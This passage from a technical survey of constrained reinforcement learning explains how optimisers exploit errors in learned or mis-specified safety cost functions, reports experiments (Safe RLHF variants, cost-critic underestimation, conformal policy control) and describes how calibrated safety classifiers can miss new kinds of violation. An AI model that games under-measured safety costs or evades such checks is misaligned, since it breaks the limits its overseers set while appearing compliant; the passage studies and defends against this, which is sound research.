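so it optimises over the wrong feasible set. Some policies that meet the true limit are missing from the set, and some that break it are included. Suppose one of the wrongly included policies earns more than the best truly feasible policy. By the argument used for the delivery car, every solution to the estimated problem then breaks the true limit.

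Optimisation favours behaviour whose cost is under-recorded, even when the recording errors average to zero. Suppose the delivery car has two reckless driving styles, each with 6 trips and 0.5 collisions a day. A faulty sensor records 0.25 collisions for the first style and 0.75 for the second, so its average is correct. Of the two, the car will use only the first, because it earns the same extra pay while using up less of the measured limit. With a limit of 0.1, it can drive that way on 37.5% of days, and its true rate is about 0.19 collisions a day. The Lagrange multiplier responds only to measured cost, so it doesn't correct this.

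The example extends the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem, because it shows that optimizing for reward also pushes the agent towards errors in the estimated cost that increase its reward. Overestimating the cost makes the agent give up some reward, while underestimating it makes the agent unsafe.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, distinguishes two sources of such errors. The cost function may leave out a hazard, which better predictions can't fix, or the function may be complete but the agent may predict the cost of its plans wrongly.

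### Evidence from training

Learned cost functions have produced policies that stay within the limit on the learned cost but exceed the limit on the true cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares three cost functions for training simulated robots with PPO-Lagrangian: the true one, one learned as in Safe RLHF, and one learned with the paper's own method. The table gives the average true cost on the three navigation tasks.

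| Task and limit | True cost function | Safe RLHF's approach | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push, 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button, 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

Li and colleagues trace the excess to rare runs with very high costs. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 10 each and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 20. A learned model could score the nine safe runs at −1 and the bad one at +5. These scores rank and label every run correctly, but their average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0.

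Their remedy trains the model to score unsafe runs above a positive margin instead of just above zero. In the example, a score of 10 for the bad run would bring the average to +0.1 and reveal the violation. During policy training, people label a small batch of new runs, and the algorithm adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share. Without these new labels, the costs on Goal and Push were 22.70 and 37.48, both over the limit. The method assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

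These results are clearer evidence that a learned cost function can give the wrong feasible set than that optimization favours errors that increase return. On Goal and Button, the policies that broke the limit earned about the same return as those trained on the true cost, and on Push they earned less. A learned cost function can also be too strict. With another one on Button, the robot's true cost was 4.26 under a limit of 40, and its return was negative.

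Even with correct costs at every step, an agent can underestimate the total cost to come. Many algorithms predict that total with a network called the cost critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why its predictions run low. When the policy is over its limit, training favours the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two predictions averages 9. Choosing the lower prediction therefore underestimates the cost on average, even though the errors in each prediction are balanced, and actions that earn a high reward by breaking the limit can then look safe.

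Gao and colleagues compared the costs predicted by CPO and a PID Lagrangian method with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that both methods consistently underestimated them. This may be part of the approximation error that Ray and colleagues blamed for CPO's failure in Safety Gym. The proposed remedy stores unsafe states that the robot has visited, adds an extra cost near them, and reduces this extra cost if predictions become too high. It reduced violations during training on eight robot tasks while keeping returns comparable. Adding a constant to every prediction worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

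### High-confidence and calibrated limits

Another response is to demand stronger evidence that a policy meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two steps to Safe RLHF. Training uses a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The finished model then takes a safety test on prompts held back from training. The developer keeps it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit:

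$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m} \;\le\; d.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ test answers, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from standard statistical tables and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. Suppose the mean is −0.1, the standard deviation is 4 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.02 and the model passes. With 1,000, the bound is +0.06, so the model fails for lack of evidence, and the developer might return to the original model.

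In one trial at each of five limits, from 0 to −12, this method always produced a model within the limit, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits. GPT-4 also rated the new method's answers more harmless in 46 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29, with the rest tied.

The guarantee covers the learned cost model's score, not actual harm. It also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so a limit of 0 has no definite meaning, even when there is high confidence that a model meets it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* depends on the cost model in the same way. It calibrates $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts, which sets the right weight for the measured cost but can't correct errors in the measurement.

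A cost model can also be calibrated against known violations. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), on robots that plan from camera images, adjusts a safety classifier using only images of violations held back from training. The classifier then catches a new violation with at least a chosen probability, provided that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. An optimiser can break that condition by finding new kinds of violation.

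A safety margin calibrated on one policy's behaviour can fail for a similar reason. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that the policy depends on the margin, which in turn depends on data from the policy. In its example, the policy that supplies the data is always safe, but the controller built with the resulting margin is not. The model errors that this controller encounters don't overlap at all with those in the calibration data.

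Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this dependence directly. They warn that estimating the risk of many policies and deploying the most ambitious one that looks safe favours policies whose risk the estimates understate. Their method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose rate of violations is already acceptable, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that may not be safe. It mixes the two by capping how much more likely an action can become:

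$$\pi_M(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\bigl(\pi_1(a \mid x),\; M\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr).$$

As $M$ grows, $\pi_M$ moves from nearly the safe policy to nearly the optimised policy. The algorithm starts with a small $M$ and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the violation rate of $\pi_M$ by reweighting violations already observed, and adds an allowance for the worst the next action could do. It stops before the total exceeds the chosen tolerance. Like coverage control, the cap limits how far selection can go, but the algorithm uses observed violations to set that limit.

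In a test that imitates the design of biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With a tolerance somewhat above 60%, the method controlled this rate and also found slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The guarantee covers the average violation rate, with a small extra term that depends on how much a single observation can change $M$. It also assumes the situations the policy faces stay the same. Most importantly, the method needs accurate records of violations. In the sequence test, a program checks every proposal exactly. For a language model's answers, people or another learned safety model would have to do the checking, and that model could itself accept unsafe answers.
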